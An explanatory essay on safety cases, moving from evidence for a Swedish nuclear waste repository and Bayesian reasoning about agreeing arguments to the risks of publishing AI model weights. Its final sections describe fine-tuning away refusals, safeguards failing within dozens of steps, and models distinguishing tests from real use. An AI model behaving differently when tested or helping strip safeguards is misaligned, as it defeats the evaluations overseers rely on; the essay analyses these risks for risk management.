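The calculation assumes that the oxygen corrodes the surface evenly, though. If it attacked only 0.3% of the surface, the same amount of corrosion would make holes about 56 millimetres deep, enough to go right through. The argument also works only for a reactant in limited supply, such as trapped oxygen. Groundwater can keep bringing other corrosive substances for as long as it flows.

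More complicated questions may need several models. For groundwater, the IAEA suggests using more than one approach or more than one team, so that reviewers can see whether different ideas about the rock lead to different results. The differences can be large. Among the estimates that EPA reported for a volcano breaking through Yucca Mountain, the highest was about 1,850 times the lowest, a range that no single model would have revealed.

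If the models agree, their result does not depend on the choices in which they differ. But two teams working from the same boreholes can both miss a fracture that no borehole crossed.

### Different barriers and competent management

A developer can test whether its barriers back each other up by removing them one at a time in the model. The French waste agency Andra did this in 2005 for a repository in clay. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's summary, safety depended on three functions: keeping water from circulating, holding the radioactive material in the waste packages, and slowing any that escaped. Andra first modelled the case in which everything worked. It then modelled seal failure, early container failure, and a borehole drilled into the repository as separate scenarios. In a final scenario, all three functions partly failed.

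Analysing barrier failures shows which matter most and whether the remaining barriers are adequate, but it covers only failures that somebody thought of. The final scenario reduces this limitation because analysts do not need to know why the functions failed, though they still have to choose how badly each one fails.

The quality of a project's management is indirect evidence, since it affects how far a regulator can trust the other evidence. The IAEA wants the safety case to describe how the operator controls its data, models and staff. In March 2005, for example, the US DOE disclosed emails by government scientists who had studied how much water soaks into Yucca Mountain. Some of the emails appeared to discuss making up quality-assurance records. Prosecutors brought no charges, but DOE had Sandia National Laboratories redo the infiltration work.

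The emails removed one of the reasons for believing the original estimates. That was enough to make DOE pay for new ones, even though the emails did not show that the originals were wrong. Careful records can show that a measurement is what the scientists say it is, but they cannot show that it was the right thing to measure.

### How a regulator reviews the case

The *Report on the European Pilot Study on the Regulatory Review* (2016), from the Belgian nuclear regulator FANC, describes how regulators and their technical advisers from Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom would examine such a case. It divides a repository project into six phases: concept, site selection, detailed design, construction, operation and the period after closure. The regulator examines the safety case at each major decision.

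The developer needs more evidence at each phase. At the concept stage, it only has to identify what safety will depend on and show that the plan is promising. When it picks a site, it must identify the main uncertainties there and show, as far as it can, that they are manageable, because a problem that later proves unmanageable could end the project. Before construction, it should have dealt with every open question that might undermine safety.

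A reviewer at that point would work roughly as follows:

1. Check that the case covers everything the regulations require and that each important claim leads back to data.
2. Audit the work behind it, such as how the developer tested its computer codes.
3. Ask specialists for advice, using only people who are independent of the developer and did not work on the parts they are reviewing.
4. Draw on the regulator's own research, and commission an outside peer review of particular topics if necessary.
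5. Send back serious problems for formal action, and record smaller ones for the developer to resolve by an agreed time.
6. Decide whether the project may proceed and on what conditions, and publish the reasons.

Steps 3 and 4 matter most when the lines of argument conflict, because a regulator with no expertise of its own would have to take the developer's word for which one is right. The regulators expect some evidence to be equivocal. When it is, they want the developer to set out the competing interpretations, say how likely each is and work out what would follow if it were true. They add that this "should not be seen as an endeavour to weaken" the safety case.

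FANC gives no formula in its report for combining the lines of argument, and it warns that more material does not necessarily make a stronger case. A regulator that finds the groundwater evidence excellent and the corrosion evidence doubtful has to judge for itself whether the first makes up for the second.

The report also urges regulators to get involved from the start, even before they have a formal role, rather than stay away for fear of compromising later decisions. Early contact can prevent expensive mistakes, but a regulator that has guided a project for thirty years may find it hard to reject. Justice Douglas had a similar fear about reactors in 1961. Independent advisers offer some protection if the regulator listens to them.

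### Whether copper corrodes in oxygen-free water

Sweden has had to settle a serious conflict of this kind. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB) plans to build the country's repository about 500 metres down at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. It chose copper for the canisters largely because copper should be stable in deep groundwater, which contains almost no dissolved oxygen once the trapped air has gone. Both versions of the Nuclear Energy Agency's text use copper's stability as their example of a thermodynamic argument, which uses energy to show whether a reaction can happen at all.

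For copper to corrode in pure water without oxygen, it would have to take oxygen from the water itself and release hydrogen:

2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

According to standard chemical tables, this reaction needs about 91 kilojoules of energy per mole. It can therefore only proceed until a minute amount of hydrogen has built up. At 25°C, that hydrogen pressure is:

p = e^(−ΔG/RT) = e^(−91,000/(8.314 × 298)) ≈ 10⁻¹⁶ bar

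ΔG is the energy needed, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Natural groundwater usually contains far more hydrogen than this, so the reaction should not start.

Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, challenged this in 1986, when he reported that copper in pure, oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen. He, Peter Szakálos and Gunnar Wikmark published further experiments in 2007. They measured hydrogen at around a thousandth of a bar, many billions of times more than the tables allow. In another experiment, copper stood in sealed flasks of water for more than fifteen years. It corroded visibly more under a palladium seal, which lets hydrogen escape, than under a platinum seal, which does not.

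The thermodynamic argument shows that copper will not turn into the known oxide. These scientists suggested that it was forming a different compound, containing hydrogen as well as oxygen, that was missing from the tables. The calculation above cannot rule out such a compound, because nobody has measured its energy.

Other laboratories tried to reproduce the result. Two groups found no such hydrogen in the late 1980s, and neither did a long series of SKB-funded experiments at Uppsala University. A 2011 test for the Swedish regulator detected some. Sceptics suggested that the hydrogen had been dissolved in the metal beforehand or had come from the steel of the apparatus. This explanation is plausible because the quantities were tiny, but it accounts for the flask results less easily.

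SKB could also point to copper in nature. Native copper, the pure metal, has survived for about a billion years on the Keweenaw Peninsula in Michigan. In Devon, in south-west England, thin sheets of it have survived in mudstone for more than 170 million years, though partly corroded. These finds are strong evidence that water alone does not destroy copper quickly. But they are open to the same objection as Cigar Lake, because copper that dissolved left nothing for geologists to find, and the groundwater at Forsmark may differ from that in Michigan or Devon.

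The last line of evidence came from SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö, where the company had buried heated copper tubes in bentonite. It dug up two of these test packages in 2019, after twenty years, and reported limited corrosion, which it attributed mainly to air trapped at the start. Critics pointed to pits in the surface and doubted that trapped air could account for all the corrosion.

This test could rule out fast corrosion of the tubes' whole surface, but not a slow process that would still matter over a million years. Corrosion averaging 50 nanometres a year would eat through 50 millimetres of copper in that time. In twenty years it would remove only one thousandth of a millimetre, which is easy to miss among the marks that trapped air had already left.

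The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority and the Land and Environment Court in Nacka gave the government their opinions on 23 January 2018, before SKB had dug up those two packages. The authority recommended approval. It thought SKB had shown that it could build a safe repository, and it expected to examine the remaining questions before construction and again before operation.

The court advised the government to approve the repository only if SKB produced more evidence about the canister. It named five uncertainties: corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting, cracking under stress, hydrogen making the copper brittle, and the effect of radiation on these processes. The court found that SKB had not yet removed enough of the doubt and that this could not wait for a later step, but it did not find that Hultquist was right.

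The regulator and the court disagreed less about the chemistry than about who should bear the burden of uncertainty and when the developer had to resolve it. The regulator could be more patient because it would review the project again. The court was deciding whether the repository was acceptable at all, and it took a view close to Shrader-Frechette's, that uncertainty about an irreversible risk should count against the developer.

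SKB submitted further material in 2019, the government approved the repository in January 2022, and the court issued an environmental permit in October 2024. Research has meanwhile narrowed the original dispute. Canadian researchers have developed a more sensitive way to measure hydrogen from copper in oxygen-free water and reported corrosion of roughly a nanometre a year or less. At one nanometre a year, the canister would lose 1 millimetre, or 2% of its thickness, in a million years, so the reaction seems too slow to matter even if it is real.

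Sulphide now looks like the more important threat. Microbes produce it underground, and nobody disputes that it corrodes copper without oxygen. Copper is therefore stable in deep groundwater only where there is very little sulphide, and SKB has to show how much will reach the canisters through the clay. The dispute over Hultquist's flasks probably did some good, because it led the court and the public to examine the canister more closely.

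### The charge that qualitative evidence is there to reassure

Critics of deep disposal, including Helen Wallace in a 2025 review, suspect that developers choose qualitative arguments because they are comforting. A billion-year-old lump of copper is easy to photograph and understand, and most people who see it will not ask about corrosion by sulphide in the water.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's own advice gives the critics some support. In 2004 it suggested that evidence from natural analogues might be "more accessible, more convincing and of more interest to the public" than complex mathematical models, and it advised developers to emphasise different arguments for different audiences. A developer who followed this advice could easily end up showing the public natural analogues such as copper, while presenting the corrosion data only to the regulator.

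Both versions of the text also say that the developer should discuss and analyse any line of evidence that does not support its case, and should readily acknowledge weak arguments. All versions of the case, whether for experts or the public, must rest on the same facts. The IAEA likewise wants the developer to discuss findings that contradict its arguments, and warns against giving the impression that the assessment has been manipulated to get a better result.

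These rules are sound, but they depend on someone finding the adverse evidence. The developer pays for most of the research and has little reason to look for results that would weaken its application. In Sweden, university scientists raised the challenge and environmental groups pressed it for years. In a country without such people, a safety case might include all the contrary evidence its author knew about and still miss the most important piece.

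Numerical results are open to the same suspicion as qualitative evidence. A calculated dose far below the limit is at least as reassuring as a piece of old copper, and far fewer people can check it. Leaving out the qualitative evidence would therefore not make a safety case more honest. A more useful test is whether the developer reports each example in full. For instance, a safety case that cites the plutonium that stayed in the ore at Oklo should also mention the iodine that escaped.

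## When agreement between lines of argument adds confidence

Suppose a developer reports five lines of argument in full, and all five suggest that its repository is safe. That should be more convincing than one favourable line. Probability theory can show when such agreement adds a lot of confidence, when it adds almost none, and when it should make a regulator suspicious. But nobody knows the right inputs for a real repository, so the theory cannot give a figure for how much confidence the agreement adds.

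The argument from agreement runs like this:

1. Each line of argument is more likely to come out favourable if the repository is safe than if it is not.
2. The lines would go wrong for different reasons, so an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.
3. If any line had come out unfavourable, the developer would have reported it.
4. All the reported lines are favourable.
5. The repository is therefore more likely to be safe than any one of the lines would suggest by itself.

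Lines of argument can be related and still add confidence when they agree. If the repository is safe, they should agree, as two accurate thermometers in the same room do. But they might also agree if the repository were unsafe, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of safety.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator starts by giving a repository an even chance of being safe. A sound line of argument comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the repository is safe and 0.2 if it is not. But the line also depends on an assumption, such as that the boreholes gave a fair sample of the rock. The assumption has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, and if it is, the line comes out favourable whether or not the repository is safe. For one line:

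P(favourable | safe) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86

P(favourable | unsafe) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44

P(safe | favourable) = 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.44) = 0.66

Now add a second line that depends on the same assumption. If the assumption is wrong, both lines come out favourable together:

P(both favourable | safe) = 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 = 0.748

P(both favourable | unsafe) = 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 = 0.328

P(safe | both favourable) = 0.748 / (0.748 + 0.328) = 0.70

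If each line has its own assumption, and the two assumptions fail independently, the single-line probabilities are simply squared:

P(safe | both favourable) = 0.86² / (0.86² + 0.44²) = 0.79

So the second line adds 13 percentage points if its assumption is separate and only about 3 if it is shared. The gap widens as the developer adds more lines:

| Favourable lines | Confidence with a shared assumption | Confidence with separate assumptions |
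|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% |
| 3 | 68% | 88% |
| 10 | 56% | 99.9% |

A weak line of argument adds little confidence. Suppose a line would come out favourable 95% of the time for a safe repository and 90% of the time for an unsafe one. A favourable result would raise an even chance that the repository is safe to only 51%. A developer would need about twelve such lines, all independent, to match the single line in the example. Some natural analogues may be this weak, because geologists can only find the deposits that survived.

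### Why unanimous evidence can be suspicious

When the lines share an assumption, the third favourable line slightly lowers confidence that the repository is safe, from 70% to 68%. Even a sound line comes out unfavourable one time in five when the repository is safe, so an unbroken run of favourable results suggests that the assumption is wrong. The probability that it is wrong starts at 30% and rises to 56% after two favourable lines and 89% after ten. As more favourable lines accumulate, the regulator becomes almost sure that they are uninformative, and confidence in safety falls back towards 50%. If a wrong assumption also made the repository more likely to be unsafe, confidence would eventually fall below 50%.

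An unfavourable result can therefore raise confidence. If two lines are favourable and a third is not, the assumption must be sound, because in this example a wrong assumption always gives a favourable result. Confidence is then 80%, compared with 68% when all three are favourable. A developer that hid the unfavourable line would weaken its own case.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. In the experiments they used, witnesses picked out a guilty person only about half the time. The analysis allowed for a 1% chance that the police had run the line-up badly, so that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from an even chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses could then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses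 were weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues note that under ancient Jewish law, a court acquitted a defendant if every judge voted for death.

A regulator cannot apply the rule this precisely, because nobody knows how often a sound study of a safe repository would give an unfavourable result. But a safety case with no unfavourable findings is a reason to ask what all the studies have in common. The fall in confidence also depends on sound lines of argument sometimes being unfavourable even when the repository is safe. If they never were, adding more lines that share the same assumption would not reduce confidence, but it could not raise it above 77% either.

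### Two-legged arguments in computing

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often combine two lines of argument, which they call legs. One leg might be a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and the other a long series of tests. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used a two-legged argument for the software in its main protection system.

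Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second leg adds. In their main example, each leg leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumptions hold, and its assumptions have a 10% chance of being wrong. They cautiously count the claim as false whenever the assumptions fail, so one leg leaves this much doubt:

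0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19

That is 81% confidence. With two legs, let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are wrong. The doubt becomes:

0.1 × (1 − r) + r

If r is 5%, confidence rises from 81% to 85.5%. If the assumptions fail independently, r is 1% and confidence rises to 89.1%. If they always fail together, r is 10% and the second leg leaves confidence at 81%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubted that independence between the assumptions was realistic. An engineer who finds that one assumption is wrong has some reason to think the team does not understand the system, and so to doubt the other assumption too.

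More evidence of one kind soon stops adding much confidence. If a program handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. But a 1% doubt about whether the tests represent real use raises the total doubt to about 2%, and more tests of the same sort cannot remove that added 1%. A performance assessment has the same limitation, because another thousand runs of a groundwater model cannot show that the model correctly describes the rock at the site.

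Littlewood and Wright (2007) found in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that adding a second line of argument can even reduce confidence. They modelled a case that combined testing a program with checking it against its written specification. The tests need an "oracle", a way to tell whether each output is correct. If the engineers misunderstood what the program was for, both the oracle and the specification may be wrong.

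In one of their examples, an assessor is 80% confident at the start that the program is safe enough. About 10,000 tests without a failure raise this to 99.96%. The program then passes the check against its specification, and confidence falls to 96.7%. It happens like this:

- The assessor thinks that very few programs are perfect, and that an imperfect program would almost never pass a check against a correct specification.
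- Any program passes a check against a wrong specification, so a pass suggests that the specification may be wrong.
- A wrong specification usually goes with a wrong oracle. The chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.
- A wrong oracle could have missed failures, so the tests are now less convincing.

Without the tests, passing the check would have raised confidence from 80% to 96.6%. Each leg therefore raises confidence on its own, but adding the check to the tests lowers it.

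Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems, and they thought some of the numbers in the example looked unlikely. In a more ordinary case, each of two legs left 12% doubt on its own, and together they left 4.5%. That is a large improvement, although an assessor who assumed the legs were independent and multiplied the doubts would have claimed 1.4%.

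### When repeated evidence confirms more than varied evidence

Philosophers of science call the idea that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it has exceptions. In their model, an instrument is either completely reliable or gives positive reports at random. Let r be the chance that it is reliable and a the chance that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report. Two positive reports of the same test result from one instrument confirm the hypothesis more than one report from each of two instruments when:

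2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) > 1

If a and r are both 0.2, the left side is 1.28, so one instrument is better. In Bovens and Hartmann's example with these values, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 50% to 80% with one instrument and to 77% with two. An instrument that gives positive reports at random a fifth of the time would give two in a row only 4% of the time, so two positive reports from the same instrument raise the chance that it is reliable from 20% to 76%. When two instruments give one positive report each, the chance for each rises to only 46%.

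This exception should rarely matter for repositories. It arises only when an unreliable source gives positive reports less than half the time, but a faulty safety argument tends to give a favourable result. For example, a flow model that leaves out a fracture will show slow groundwater in every run. If a faulty source always gives a positive report, two separate sources always provide more confirmation than one.

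Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, similarly objected that unreliable sources may be systematically biased rather than random. Under that assumption, two fully independent sources provide stronger support than a single source, but the thesis can still fail when the sources are only partly independent.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, extended this model to sources that test different consequences of a hypothesis. They confirmed that sources with entirely separate reasons for error always do better than sources that share them all, but found that testing a different consequence does not always do better than retesting the same one. If neither consequence was very likely even under the hypothesis, finding both may suggest that the source is biased, as the third favourable line did in the repository example. They concluded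 that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. In the model in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, reliable sources make random errors and biased ones only lean in one direction, and the thesis fails in considerably fewer cases.

It matters more to a regulator whether one mistake could have produced two lines of argument than whether they cover different subjects. A study of copper and a study of clay may add little to each other if both rely on the same faulty water samples.

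### What a repository's lines have in common

Much of the evidence in a safety case usually depends on the same site data. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes how a developer can combine its measurements into a "geosynthesis", a three-dimensional picture of the site that supplies data to the models of individual processes. This is sensible because models that use contradictory data cannot all be right, but it means that agreement between the models is not evidence that the data are correct.

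The calculated dose, most of the complementary indicators, and many estimates of container lifetime also depend on the same model of groundwater flow.

Some shared assumptions are harder to spot. The survival of the Cigar Lake uranium ore, the slow dissolving of spent fuel and the stability of copper all depend on the surrounding water containing almost no oxygen, even though they involve three different materials. If oxygen-rich water reached the repository, for example as meltwater from a future ice sheet, all three arguments would weaken.

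Finally, the same organisation usually decides what to study and what to present. Suppose a developer presents two favourable lines with separate assumptions, which in the worked example gives 79% confidence. If it had actually commissioned five such studies and picked two favourable ones to present, the probabilities would be quite different. At least two of the five would come out favourable 99.8% of the time for a safe repository and 73% of the time for an unsafe one:

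P(safe | two presented) = 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.729) = 0.58

The two studies are just as good as before, but the regulator has learned much less from them. Even an honest developer can cause this by repeating an unfavourable experiment because the result looks like a mistake, and accepting a favourable one without repeating it.

### What independent review and rival models can repair

Independent reviewers are good at finding errors in reasoning and arithmetic. A second team that analyses the same data may avoid the first team's mistakes, but if the data are wrong, both teams will probably be wrong. Even a large number of expert reviewers can miss a shared error. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physical constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists had overestimated the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century, even though they had colleagues and rivals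 all over the world to check them.

Rival models can test a shared assumption about how groundwater moves. One team might treat the rock as evenly porous, for example, and another as a network of fractures. If only one model predicts low flows, the developer knows what to investigate next. Testing the data behind both models requires new measurements, preferably of a different kind, such as the age of the groundwater.

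Checking a shared assumption can be worth more than adding another line. In the worked example, two lines that shared an assumption gave 70% confidence. If new boreholes cut the chance that the assumption is wrong from 30% to 10%, the same two lines give:

P(safe | both favourable) = (0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1) = 0.83

That is better than the 79% from two lines with separate assumptions. A third line that relied on the unchecked assumption would have given 68%.

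Selective reporting needs a different remedy. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends external peer review, but reviewers who see only the finished safety case cannot count the studies the developer left out. A regulator can partly address this by requiring the developer to list its planned studies before it has the results, and then account for each one. The list would not reveal studies that nobody thought of, or that the developer avoided for fear of the results. The regulator needs its own research budget, or outside critics with access to the site and the data, to identify those.

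### Agreement and chains of argument

Lines of argument that agree each support the same claim. In a chain, every step must hold or the conclusion does not follow. If the steps are independent and step i has a probability pᵢ of being true, the whole chain holds with probability:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an argument depends on five independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 77%. With twenty steps it is 36%. Adding a necessary step can only lower confidence in the conclusion or leave it unchanged, but adding another line of argument for the same conclusion may raise it.

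*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about people misusing an advanced AI model for cyberattacks, where the argument held only if all of its claims were true. The paper suggested that high confidence in the individual claims would be very hard to reach, especially where they depended on judgements about the future, and harder still for the safety case as a whole. It also suggested that using several different sub-arguments might help. If two independent arguments support a step, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong.

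A shared assumption has the opposite effect in a chain of argument, where every step must hold. If all five steps are true whenever one assumption is, and that assumption is 95% likely, the chain is 95% likely to hold. If the steps were independent and each 95% likely, the figure would be 77%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore place too much confidence in agreeing lines of argument and too little in a chain.

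Steps in a single argument can be mistaken for separate lines of argument. In the Swedish design, the copper canister lasts if little sulphide reaches it, little sulphide reaches it if the clay stays dense, and the clay stays dense if groundwater does not wash it away. Favourable chapters on copper, clay and groundwater in a safety case are therefore three steps of one argument for a durable canister. If each step is 95% likely to hold, the canister is only 86% likely to last. A reviewer can check whether chapters depend on each other in this way by deleting one. Without the groundwater chapter, the other two no longer show that the canister will survive, because nothing shows that the clay will stay in place. The slow movement of radioactive atoms through the rock might still keep doses low if the canister failed, but that argument needs its own evidence about groundwater, which may come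 from the same boreholes.

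## What evidence exists about a model whose weights are published

Publishing an AI model's weights is much like closing a repository, because nobody can count on correcting a mistake afterwards. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model on their own computers and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests to the model over the internet.

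Unlike a repository, a finished model can be run and tested before the decision to publish its weights. The main difficulty is predicting what other people will turn it into.

### What publication ends

In April 2025 OpenAI updated a closed model, GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. OpenAI could not recall those copies even if it took down the download page.

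Publishing the weights also ends monitoring. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse in their requests and close accounts. An open-weight model may be running on a computer with no internet connection, where the developer can't see how it is used. The developer also can't correct the model for every user at once, as it could with a closed model. A correction reaches only people who choose to install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version.

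Finally, users can remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which anyone running the model can leave out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training, called fine-tuning, can undo them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals by accident. Most users do not need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because one capable group can do it and share the modified model.

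A developer can see some real use of a model before publishing its weights, while it can still stop. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese company Z.AI first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last. This account comes from Z.AI itself, whose staff helped write the framework. Even after a staged release, publishing the weights cannot be undone, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses.

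### How far open models trail closed ones

The evidence needed before a release depends on what the model can do. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the gap with an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, it found the last date on which the best model overall was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

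The lag depends on what counts as catching up. It grows to six months if the open model must score higher, rather than just too close to call. The average gap was 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months looks like the low end of the range.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot prepare for, and companies do not always release their best closed models. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that the usual comparisons may not show what either kind of model can do in practice, because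 they run models in simple set-ups without the software tools the models were trained to use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, was the most capable open-weight model it had tested on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November in longer exercises on simulated networks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

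*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's publication list, includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened since July.

Open models are usually published some months after closed models of similar ability come into use. This lag helps safety because the closed models' developers can already see how customers have tried to abuse those models. But those customers faced safeguards and the risk of losing their accounts, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people will do without either.

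### What capability tests can show

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main ways to assess whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers run automated tests, ask specialists to probe the model for dangerous behaviour, and hold trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help.

In one automated test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online. For each procedure, the scientists described a mistake and its result, and the model had to identify the mistake. OpenAI kept 52 procedures and gave the same kind of questions to 12 experts for comparison. The questions are harmless, but they test practical know-how that a novice would lack.

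A low score on such a test can reflect the model's refusal to answer rather than a lack of ability. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on another biology test because it declined the questions. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to search the web better, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have measured its willingness to help, which anyone with the weights can change. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so testing only the released version becomes more misleading as models grow.

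Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Tse and colleagues, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That claim is a little too strong if a model fails at simple steps that any attack would require, since such a failure is some evidence of safety. But a low score may mean only that the testers did not know how to elicit the model's full abilities.

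### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to deal with this by acting as the attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train an existing model further but not build one like it from scratch. They then did that further training themselves, using OpenAI's own methods.

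The study had three parts:

1. They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities.
2. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to the web, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.
3. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the biology version also with open-weight models from other companies.

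OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" level of capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level in both fields, so o3 served as the point of comparison.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level or slightly ahead on most, clearly ahead on one |
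| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 |
| Cybersecurity tests | Worse on all of them | Not compared |

In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. On professional-level hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of software might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system the attempts would probably attract attention.

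Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the specially trained versions did not reach the High level.

Wallace and colleagues gave their own model extra training and tools but did not do the same for the other open models they compared it with, so they probably overstated its lead. If another open model matched it despite this disadvantage, the release was unlikely to add much.

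The comparison with o3 could also understate the risk. It holds only if o3 is really below the High level, the tests measure what an attacker needs, and the extra training brought out nearly everything gpt-oss can do. Wallace and colleagues admit doubts about the last two. Their training data were limited, most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and their tools were basic, so a later attacker may have better ones. EPA had the same worry about bounding calculations for Yucca Mountain.

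The result also applies to only one model, gpt-oss-120b. On Epoch AI's index, that model scores about 141 and o3 about 147. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152. The index measures general ability, not skill in biology, but given these scores, we can't assume that Kimi K2.6 would also fall below o3 in biology.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

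Fine-tuning can easily make a model willing to share what it knows, so some developers try to stop it from learning dangerous things. They remove documents on subjects such as dangerous pathogens from the text used for the main stage of training. Someone who wants the model to have the missing knowledge then has to teach it.

The best-known study of this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. Casper and colleagues report that its filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and that the filtered models resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, so this favourable summary is not independent. But Tse and colleagues also cite two other studies with similar results, and say the filtering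 did not affect unrelated tasks.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data had no visible effect.

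These findings do not necessarily conflict. If 100 documents explain a technique, removing half of them leaves 50 from which the model can still learn it, whereas removing 99% leaves one. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works well when it removes material on a whole field of science, but poorly for narrow topics or for general attitudes such as a readiness to refuse. Filtering is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

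Even a thorough filter limits only the information in the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many users now connect models to a search engine, so filtering protects best where the information is hard to find. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a large model with no knowledge of a subject is also worse at searching for information about it, as a person would be.

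### How long safeguards last

Researchers test how durable a safeguard is by attacking it. They train a finished model further on harmful material and record how many steps it takes for the dangerous behaviour to return. They may also alter the model in other ways, such as merging it with another model or compressing it.

Most safeguards added after the main training fail quickly. Casper and colleagues report that even the most advanced methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the kinds of defences that developers often claim can withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues describe a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

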